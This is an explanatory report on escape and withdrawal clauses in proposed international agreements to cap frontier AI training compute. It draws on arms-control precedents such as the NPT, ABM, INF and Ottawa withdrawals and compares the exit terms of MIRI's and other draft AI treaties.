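# Escape clauses in AI agreements: how members could respond when outsiders advance

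## What problem are escape clauses meant to solve?

An escape clause is a treaty rule that lets states stop observing a limit, or observe a looser one, without breaking the treaty. Arms-control treaties have long included such rules, and anyone drafting an international limit on artificial intelligence has to decide whether to copy them. No binding international limit on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) exists yet, so there are only draft texts and arguments about them. Here, a "member" is a state bound by an agreement, and an "outsider" is one that never joined or has left.

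Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the size of the training runs that produce new AI models. Two years later, a third state, which never signed the agreement and so isn't bound by it, buys a large stock of advanced chips and starts building a data center. Once the data center opens, that state will be able to train at the cap, and later above it, while the two members must stay within the limit. They will want to know what the agreement lets them do in response, and how soon.

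In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper on how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) treats almost the same case as representative. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, and that the states outside the agreement have much less capability, though enough to matter. One of those states then obtains the chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, which puts it roughly level with the leading members.

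### What the limit restrains, and how an outsider gets past it

Training a model means performing an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which gradually set the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Developers count these operations in FLOP. A compute limit is a ceiling on the FLOP that anyone may spend on training one model, and the quantity is simple to work out:

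training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

In an invented but realistic example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would take 200 days. An outsider with less hardware than the members can therefore still reach the limit by running its chips for longer, although a big data center would let it reach the limit sooner and go further.

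Under a compute limit, models can still improve through better training data and algorithms, as Finke points out. This is partly reassuring for members, since an outsider that reaches the cap still has to match their methods before it matches their models. But outsiders can improve their methods too. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty to halt work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The team accepts that an outsider's algorithmic progress could eventually cancel the members' advantage in chips. It expects this to take a state with little computing power many years, but gives no calculation to support that estimate.

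Building new computing facilities is the slowest way for an outsider to catch up and the easiest to detect. An outsider could also steal a member's model weights or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both routes avoid much of the computation that counts toward the limit, and neither requires a construction site that satellites could photograph.

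Even building a frontier data center can take only months. Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale facility, and about four months as the fastest completed build of any frontier facility. Those figures come from the countries and companies that are best at this, and an outsider would probably be slower. But Finke also puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and a lead that short can disappear in about the time it takes to build a data center.

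### Why states mind losing a lead

Governments treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, which makes restraint hard even for a government that takes the dangers seriously. In September 2026, President Trump said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but find forceful joint action very difficult because both have declared AI valuable for global competition.

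Fear of being overtaken can discourage countries from signing an agreement. MIRI reports the common objection that countries will not give up a lead only for a less careful country to overtake them. Companies also have a reason to lobby their governments against joining, because they would bear the cost of complying with the limit while competing with foreign firms that don't. MIRI also concedes that a halt by the leading country alone would probably achieve little, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on.

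Members could try to deal with the outsider directly instead of loosening their own limit, which is mostly what MIRI recommends. Under its proposal, members would give countries that join access to their computing clusters for approved uses. They would deny AI services and, above all, chips to countries that stay out. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory they use. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could therefore cut off almost anyone else. If an outsider pursued superintelligence anyway, members would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and, in the extreme, to disabling or destroying hardware.

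If all of that worked, members would rarely need an escape clause. The approach looks weakest against a state that already holds a large stock of chips, so MIRI calls it vital to bring such states in. Finke, by contrast, assumes that members may have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. A government that shares this doubt will need more than a promise that the coalition will stop every rival. It will ask what happens to its own obligations if the coalition fails.

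An escape clause's usefulness to a member also depends on what that member fears. Releasing members from the limit makes sense if the danger is falling behind a rival. MIRI fears that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, lifting the limit because one reckless project has started would only add more projects.

### Three kinds of clause

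| Clause | Event that activates it | Who decides | What happens to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to withdraw | A member concludes that staying in has become too dangerous; many treaties require it to point to extraordinary events | That member alone | It stops binding that member once a notice period has run, and still binds the rest |
| Entry-into-force condition | A set number or list of states ratifies | The negotiators, who write the condition, and then each state that ratifies or refuses | It binds nobody until enough states, or the right ones, are in |
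| Suspension trigger | A stated event, such as an outsider's training run above a set size | Depends on the text: each member, a treaty body, or no one if the change is automatic | It rises or lapses for the members while the rest of the treaty stays in place |

In the case of the third state's data center, a right to withdraw would let the United States give notice, wait out the notice period and then train any model it wanted. China would still be inside the agreement, but the United States would now be an outsider far stronger than the one that caused the alarm, so China would presumably leave as well. Withdrawal is the bluntest of these tools because it removes inspections and every other obligation along with the limit.

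An entry-into-force condition does its work earlier. Had the two governments seen the third state as a contender, they could have refused to be bound until it ratified. The condition is no help against a contender that nobody had thought of, or one that emerges after the treaty is running. (Strictly, it postpones an obligation instead of ending one, but it answers the same worry about restraint that others don't share.)

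A suspension trigger might let both members go to, say, twice the old cap while keeping their inspectors in each other's data centers. The members would have difficulty confirming that the triggering event had happened, because the outsider has not agreed to inspections and has strong reasons to keep its numbers secret.

All three give members an interest, sometimes a harmful one, in what outsiders do. MIRI warns that members could secretly move research to countries the agreement doesn't cover. A member that wanted to escape the limit could even help an outsider advance far enough to trigger the clause.

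### What the law provides if the treaty is silent

Negotiators could leave out escape clauses and rely on general treaty law. Its main source is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets default rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. The Convention's default rules do little to help a member worried about an outsider's advances.

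Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Two members equally alarmed by the third state could agree to drop their cap. In an agreement among China and the NATO countries, any one of more than thirty governments could withhold its consent.

Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty with no exit provision unless it can show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice, and by the end of that period the outsider could have finished even a gigawatt-scale site.

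Under Article 60, a serious violation by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. This is the natural remedy if China or the United States cheats. It doesn't address the third state, which isn't a party to the treaty and so can't violate it.

That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. A state may rely on such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Courts read these conditions strictly. In the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case, Hungary invoked the rule to get out of a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube, citing political upheaval, worsening economics and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997 and held that the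 plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

Finke suggests that one likely way to satisfy Article 62 is for a state outside the agreement to gain a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. This seems plausible for the essential-basis condition, since states that accept a cap because they are comfortably ahead of everyone outside the agreement could fairly call their lead a basis of their consent.

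The other conditions are harder to meet. Outsiders catching up is the standard objection to AI agreements, so a government that negotiated one in the 2020s would struggle to call it unforeseen. The obligation itself also hardly changes, because a member has to keep its training runs under the same number of FLOP before and after the third state builds its data center. Complying becomes a heavier burden, but a court might well decide that this is not a radical transformation. A sympathetic tribunal could decide otherwise, but few defense ministries would want to depend on one.

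Invoking Article 62 is also slow. A state must notify the other parties and normally wait three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a settlement, but they have no deadline for reaching one. Members could strengthen their position by stating in the preamble that their consent depends on no outsider coming close. But if negotiators are willing to do that, they might as well write an escape clause.

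An express clause can settle in advance which events count, who judges them and how long a member must wait. Finke gives a further reason to want one. Governments are likely to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views in other policy areas, so they will prefer agreements with a plausible way out. A state that sees no lawful way out is also more likely to break the rules. Finke assumes that members cannot physically switch off one another's AI development, so the main penalty for a violation is damage to reputation. A state that leaves legally suffers less of that damage. This may persuade a hesitant state to join, but it also makes leaving easier for a state with poor reasons.

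### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but their leaders have announced nothing that would limit development. In September 2026, the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to a standing AI dialogue, with another round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

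*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on September 26 Trump said the United States would not slow down AI and should not cooperate with China on it: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he met the heads of most of the large American AI companies, several of whom had called for a slowdown. Afterwards he rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety, according to Gillund's (2026) *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* in the Norwegian daily Klassekampen.

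The two leaders met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. Trump told the gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's official account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Two days before that report, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

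One firmer understanding came out of Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to train models of any size. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip supply and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

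## What does the supreme-interests clause allow, and how have states used exit rights?

The supreme-interests clause, the usual exit right in arms control, lets a state withdraw from a treaty when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. American, British and Soviet negotiators first wrote it into the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A longer version appears in Article X.1 of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five nuclear-armed states and commits all other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. Anyone drafting an exit clause for an agreement that limits AI is likely to start from Article X.1.

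### What Article X.1 requires

The article gives each party a right to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized the country's supreme interests. It describes withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. The treaty defines none of these terms and provides no court, committee or vote to check the decision.

An ordinary dispute between governments presumably doesn't count as an extraordinary event. Some lawyers would count only events that the parties couldn't foresee or thought very unlikely. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, a study of Iran's possible grounds for leaving the NPT, rejects this test as too strict. The negotiators treated a breach by another member as a good reason to leave, and breaches are foreseeable. The looser test makes the clause more useful to a worried member than the Vienna Convention's rule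 on changed circumstances, because an outsider catching up could count as an extraordinary event even if everyone had foreseen it.

Another state's bomb program clearly relates to the subject matter of the NPT. Evans thinks a government could reasonably interpret "subject matter" more broadly, since all arms-control treaties concern security in some way. In a treaty that limits training compute, an outsider's very large training run would clearly relate to the subject matter. An outsider's new missile fleet probably wouldn't, unless other members accepted the broader interpretation.

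"Supreme interests" is usually taken to mean national security. The events must already "have jeopardized" those interests, which makes the clause narrower than some governments wanted. According to *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004), Brazil proposed in 1967 to include circumstances that might arise later and might affect a country's interests, but the final text does not include them. A member that spots a half-built data center therefore can't rely only on how the site might be used in two years, and would have to argue that the construction already endangers its interests. A determined government could do that, since each member decides for itself whether its interests are in jeopardy.

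A departing state must give three months' notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council, and must state which events it considers to have jeopardized its interests. The delay gives the others time to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its absence. The article doesn't say what follows if a state gives short notice or leaves out its reasons. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada argues that such a state has violated a procedural duty and might owe some reparation, but has still left. Asada, quoted in Joyner's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012), compares this to self-defense. The UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council, and most don't, but they keep the right to defend themselves.

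Later treaties reused the supreme-interests formula but changed the notice period and who had to be notified. The Ottawa Convention on landmines then dropped the requirement for extraordinary events.

| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice period | Who must receive notice | Statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (Article IV) | Extraordinary events that have jeopardized supreme interests | Three months | All other parties | Not required |
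| NPT, 1968 (Article X.1) | Same | Three months | All other parties and the Security Council | Required |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Same | Six months | The other party | Required |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Same | Six months | The other party | Required |
| Ottawa Convention, 1997 (Article 20) | None needed | Six months, or longer if the state is at war | All other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | Required in full |

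### How the drafters covered China without naming it

The supreme-interests clause began partly as a response to concerns about states outside the treaty. In August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed a test ban that listed acceptable reasons for withdrawing. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, quote the draft in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The reasons included a breach by another party and a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty, in circumstances that might jeopardize the withdrawing party's security. Nielsen and Simpson mention a third reason, explosions that nobody could trace to a particular state. The draft would also have let a worried party call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

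The likely outsider was China, which nobody expected to join. Some senators might have opposed a treaty that kept the United States from resuming atmospheric tests if China started its own. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, disliked the list. He held that any state could abandon an obligation that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he did not want the wording to hint to China that others were planning for its future actions. The negotiators dropped the conference and compromised on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty," which covered a Chinese bomb without mentioning one.

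China tested its first bomb above ground in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and continued atmospheric testing until 1980. France also stayed out, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. The Anglo-American draft had listed such tests by outsiders as a ground for leaving, but no member left. The most likely explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead and could keep testing underground, so the outsiders' tests put them at little disadvantage. Members of an AI agreement that left them no similar way to keep developing would have more reason to leave if outsiders advanced.

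The same issues came back in the NPT negotiations in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The United States wanted an exit clause to win over the Senate. The Soviet Union thought it unnecessary, because a sovereign state can always leave, and feared that a clause might imply there was no other way out. As a compromise, Article X.1 sets conditions for withdrawal but opens by affirming sovereignty. West Germany and Italy cared about the exit clause because they worried that NATO might dissolve and were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever while others kept theirs. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that would qualify as grounds for withdrawal.

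In 1967, Nigeria proposed letting a member leave if another state's failure to join endangered the balance of power in its region. Canada objected that this would delay ratification, presumably because a state that could leave over a neighbor's absence would also have reason to wait for the neighbor to join first, and the neighbor could reason the same way. Nigeria then offered a vaguer formula that would have added "important international developments" as a ground for withdrawal. Egypt wanted a stricter test and opposed leaving the matter to each state's absolute discretion. It would have tied withdrawal to breaches of the treaty, or to a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another. The superpowers kept their own wording despite these proposals.

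Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators had two situations in mind, a breach by a member and an act by an outsider. The negotiators seem to have given little thought to a member that would leave without either. India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, and Pakistan did so in 1998. Both were outside the NPT, and no member left in response. North Korea, the only state to have announced a withdrawal, is much closer to the case the negotiators seem to have largely overlooked.

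### Who may reject a state's reasons?

Bunn and Rhinelander argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005) that the Security Council can stop a withdrawal. The NPT's drafters took the withdrawal clause from the test-ban treaty and added requirements that a departing state notify the Council and state its reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the drafters would hardly have added these requirements unless they expected the Council to act on them. During the negotiations, Brazil complained that the additions restricted the right to leave. The Soviet delegate replied that the treaty's effectiveness was tied to the Council's responsibility for international peace, and the wording stayed.

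The UN Charter empowers the Security Council to act against threats to the peace, and in 1992 the Council's members declared the spread of nuclear weapons to be such a threat. Bunn and Rhinelander infer that the Council may delay a withdrawal, forbid it or attach conditions to it. They add that the Council can still act after the three-month notice period ends.

Joyner thinks that the withdrawing state alone decides whether its reasons justify leaving. The article gives the right to "each party," leaves the decision to that party, and requires it only to state the events it "regards" as having jeopardized its interests. In Joyner's view, the only constraint is the general duty to carry out treaties in good faith, which rules out pretexts. Other governments and the Council may criticize the state's reasons but can't overrule them. In 2007, the United States similarly told other NPT members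 that the treaty gave nobody the power to stop a withdrawal, even one on frivolous grounds. Evans agrees with Joyner and considers good faith a weak check, but thinks a state with solid reasons can expect a milder reaction.

Joyner has the better argument about the wording, because "if it decides" most naturally leaves the decision to the withdrawing state. But the Council's authority doesn't depend on Article X.1, since the Charter would let it order a state to halt a weapons program whether or not that state had validly left the treaty. Whether the Council can keep a state in the treaty against its will remains disputed. It tried to in 2009, when it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. Evans acknowledges that some lawyers might call the demand an abuse of the Council's powers, but finds the Council's justification persuasive because North Korea was openly building nuclear weapons.

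The practical obstacle is the veto, which lets any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, block an order. An AI treaty that copied Article X.1 would therefore give the Council no power to restrain the two states whose departure would matter most. The Council might still restrain a smaller member if neither of them was protecting it.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that members aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, soon concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to visit more sites, and North Korea refused. After the agency's board backed the inspectors, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on March 12, 1993. It blamed what it called the inspectors'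 bias and Team Spirit, an American–South Korean military exercise.

Neither complaint was about an outsider, since the United States and South Korea were both NPT members. Bunn and Timerbaev find both reasons inadequate. The two armies had held such exercises many times before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. The American, British and Russian governments also questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, report that most of the Security Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in, but China wouldn't agree. The Council instead called on North Korea to reconsider and admit the inspectors. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect. Negotiations then led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994, which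 froze North Korea's plutonium production for most of a decade.

In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On January 10, 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, reasoning that 89 days of notice had already run in 1993. It also made new complaints, saying that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was preparing a pre-emptive attack. Asada thinks North Korea was out of the treaty by April 10, three months after the announcement, despite the defective notice.

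China again kept the Security Council from acting. The Council first imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than three years after the exit. NPT members have never agreed on whether North Korea really left. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, describes how conference officials handled the problem. They kept the country's nameplate behind the chair's desk, so that they neither displayed it nor threw it away. (Christopher Ford was the American assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until January 2021.)

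North Korea's withdrawal reflects poorly on the supreme-interests clause but better on the NPT's inspections. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT worked by exposing the violations before North Korea left, which gave other governments credible evidence and grounds to respond. The same argument would apply to an AI agreement only if its inspectors were fast. A plutonium program takes years, while a frontier training run may take a few months, so a member could finish a run between the first suspicion of a violation and the formal finding.

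Several governments later tried to make leaving the NPT less attractive. Germany proposed that a state violating the treaty should be unable to withdraw. France proposed that a departing state should lose the use of any nuclear equipment and material it had acquired as a member. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, suggested that the Security Council settle the consequences of withdrawal in advance. Under one version of his plan, the Council would decide now that any withdrawal by a proven violator threatens international peace, which would make it harder for one permanent member to shield a friendly state that later withdrew.

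None of these ideas became binding. Ford says that Russia and China don't want to make leaving harder for governments that trouble the United States, and that many non-aligned countries consider the NPT unfair and want to keep the exit open. Ford sees some merit in this resistance, because states joined on terms that included a right to leave. Ford doubts that anyone could in good conscience insist that Poland or Japan stay in the treaty without nuclear weapons if American alliances collapsed and Russia or China threatened to overrun it. But Ford says that no state that has left or threatened to leave was in such a position.

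A rule on returning equipment would also have recovered little from North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that its main reactor followed a published British design and that its uranium probably came from its own mines. The computing access that MIRI would offer to joiners has the same weakness, because a departing state's engineers would keep what they had learned even if members cut off its access.

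### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the clearest example of a great power using the clause because of threats from outsiders. The treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, limited defenses against long-range missiles. The Bush administration gave six months' notice on December 13, 2001, and the United States left on June 13, 2002. The administration said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative. It added that other states and terrorist groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them.

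The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union's successors, so those other states were all outsiders. The fear had some basis, because North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, still finds none of the stated US reasons persuasive, and observes that the missile defenses the United States was planning would have violated the treaty. One of Ahlström's objections is that the spread of weapons isn't really the subject of a treaty about defenses. Evans seems right to answer that a limit on missile defense has a great deal to do with who is building missiles. Evans also cites another lawyer, Penney, who accepts the new threats as a good-faith reason but considers the Soviet collapse, which had happened a decade earlier, too old to count.

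The administration probably believed in the threat from outsiders and also used it to justify a step that many of its members had wanted for years. The supreme-interests clause doesn't require anyone to separate the two motives.

Russia accepted the American right to leave. It abandoned START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had not yet entered into force, and the two countries signed a replacement in May 2002. Ahlström worried that the United States and North Korea had left treaties in quick succession without penalty, and that this might make it easier for other states to leave. Russia responded more fully in 2018, when President Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear delivery systems and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

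### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. On February 2, 2019, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russia's 9M729 missile, which the United States considered a violation, and said Russia's continued non-compliance had jeopardized American supreme interests. Russia denied the charge, suspended its own obligations and accused the United States of wanting to build such missiles anyway. NATO allies supported the United States. The treaty ended on August 2.

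China had never been a party to the treaty, and over three decades it had built up the kind of missiles that the treaty banned for its two members. Admiral Harry Harris, then head of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. President Trump mentioned China when he announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave, but Pompeo gave Russian non-compliance as the only formal ground.

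How much China contributed to the American withdrawal can only be inferred, because Russia's missile might have been reason enough. American conduct afterwards is consistent with concern about both countries. The United States tested a previously prohibited cruise missile less than three weeks after the treaty ended. In 2024 its army sent a launcher for missiles of this range to the Philippines, from where the missiles could reach southern China. Washington and Moscow had both suggested a wider treaty that included China, but China wasn't interested. A breach by a treaty partner is about the safest reason a departing state can give, and the United States didn't need to add a more debatable one. A government with several motives will generally declare the one that is easiest to defend, so its stated reasons are weak evidence of why it left.

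### The Ottawa Convention

The five European withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, are the most recent case and the clearest example of members reacting to an outsider. Russia, China and the United States never joined the convention. Under Article 20, a member can withdraw without citing an extraordinary event, though it must fully explain its reasons. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state engaged in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends.

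On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armed forces needed more freedom in how they defended the border. Finland's government announced on April 1 that it also intended to leave. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. The withdrawals took effect six months after each state gave formal notice, on December 27, 2025 for the three Baltic states, January 10, 2026 for Finland and February 20, 2026 for Poland.

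Russia was already outside the convention, with a large stock of mines, when these five countries joined between 2003 and 2012. They accepted that imbalance until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on an enormous scale. If governments treat AI the same way, members may tolerate an outsider's capability but would be more likely to leave once they expected the outsider to use it against them.

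Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the convention. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said Norway regretted Finland's decision to leave, and warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometers long and Finland's is more than 1,300, so the two armies face different problems. Still, the two governments responded differently to the same outsider's conduct. About 160 states remained in the convention after the five left.

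Ukraine was also a member, and the wartime rule prevented it from leaving while it was fighting. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. A rule like this gives a state that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, and the five may have had this in mind. An AI agreement that prohibited members from leaving during a crisis could likewise lead them to leave before one.

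The five exits also show that a notice period can understate how long leaving takes. The Baltic states needed about nine months from the ministers' recommendation to the day withdrawal took effect, and Poland needed eleven, because their parliaments had to act before the six-month notice period could start. Both waits are far longer than the fastest data-center build that Finke cites.

### Iran

Iran may be the next state to use Article X.1. Israel and the United States attacked it on February 28, 2026. A memorandum of understanding in June gave the United States and Iran 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but the period ended in August without a clear result, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave the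 NPT and that its decision would depend on U.S. behavior. At about the same time, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By November 1 Rezaei was saying that Iran could withdraw if the attacks resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

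Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in late November. On November 23, Azizi, a senior lawmaker, said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said the same day that Iran had made no decision. He added that Iran would consult Moscow and Beijing but decide national security matters itself, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

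Iran would have little trouble writing a statement of reasons for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joyner argued in 2012 that its grievances over sanctions, sabotage and the killing of its scientists were at least as compelling as the American grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. Evans wrote in 2021 that Iran's case was arguably stronger than the case for earlier withdrawals. Both wrote before the 2026 war. Ford is far less sympathetic and describes Iran's threats to leave as a way to extort concessions.

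If Iran left the NPT, an outsider would be part of the explanation, since Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. But Iran has stayed in for more than fifty years despite Israel's arsenal, and Rezaei's stated condition for leaving is a renewal of the attacks.

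## How would a state leave the AI agreements proposed so far?

The AI agreements proposed so far use the supreme-interests wording almost unchanged, so they largely agree on when a state may leave. They differ on how long it must wait and whether it may keep its chips. MIRI's proposed treaty to halt work on superintelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the strictest terms. Finke recommends a much shorter wait and places no conditions on the departing state's hardware. A treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, which would cap training compute worldwide, sets a waiting period between those two.

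| Proposal | Ground for leaving | Notice period | Who receives notice | The leaver's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), Article XV | Extraordinary events that have jeopardized supreme interests | 12 months | The treaty's technical body | It must give up or disable every large cluster |
| Miotti–Wasil treaty, Article XIII | Same, with a statement of the events | 6 months | The UN Secretary-General | No rule, so it keeps them |
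| Finke | Extraordinary events | 4 months | Not specified | No rule, so it keeps them |

### Leaving without the chips

The MIRI draft has no end date. A withdrawing member must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the treaty's inspections, but doesn't have to give reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the draft's models, requires a departing state to send its reasons to every other member and to the UN Security Council, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

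The draft's hardware requirements are far stricter. During the 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop, train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. A cluster is large if its capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover the clusters of well-funded university laboratories as well as those of big AI companies.

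Article XV adds that a state that leaves can still face "Protective Actions" under Article XII, the draft's term for the cyber operations and last-resort strikes on hardware described earlier. Any member may take these actions when it has credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the treaty is working toward superintelligence. Members promise not to retaliate against each other's Protective Actions or treat them as provocations. A state that has left is no longer bound by that promise and might well regard a strike on its data centers as an act of war.

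If the United States gave notice under this draft because a third state was building a large data center, it would spend the next year dismantling its own capacity and would leave with no large clusters and no equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to rebuild to get ahead of the third state, the treaty would allow China to sabotage the effort. The only response to the third state that the draft offers is Article XII, which the United States could use just as well without leaving. Leaving would free a government from inspections and from the treaty's ban on certain AI research, but would not let it compete.

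Scher and colleagues designed it this way because they fear that if one country left to race, others would follow. They cite North Korea, which left the NPT and accepted sanctions to get the bomb. They also hope that supervised dismantling will make force less likely, since other states would have little reason to attack one that demonstrably can't build superintelligence. They acknowledge that these requirements go beyond any earlier withdrawal clause they found. The 12-month period has a precedent in the Outer Space Treaty, but here it is meant to leave enough time for the dismantling. A state that wanted a different arrangement would have to negotiate it separately.

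The draft's compute limit is a further reason for this approach, though the draft does not present it as one. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than developers used for several models already available in 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, about 300 H100s, costing around $9 million at 2025 prices, would reach the limit in 100 days. An outsider could run them in an existing building. If members could resume training whenever an outsider reached the limit, the treaty might not last a year. With a limit this low, the treaty has to depend on keeping chips away from outsiders and stopping the projects that members find.

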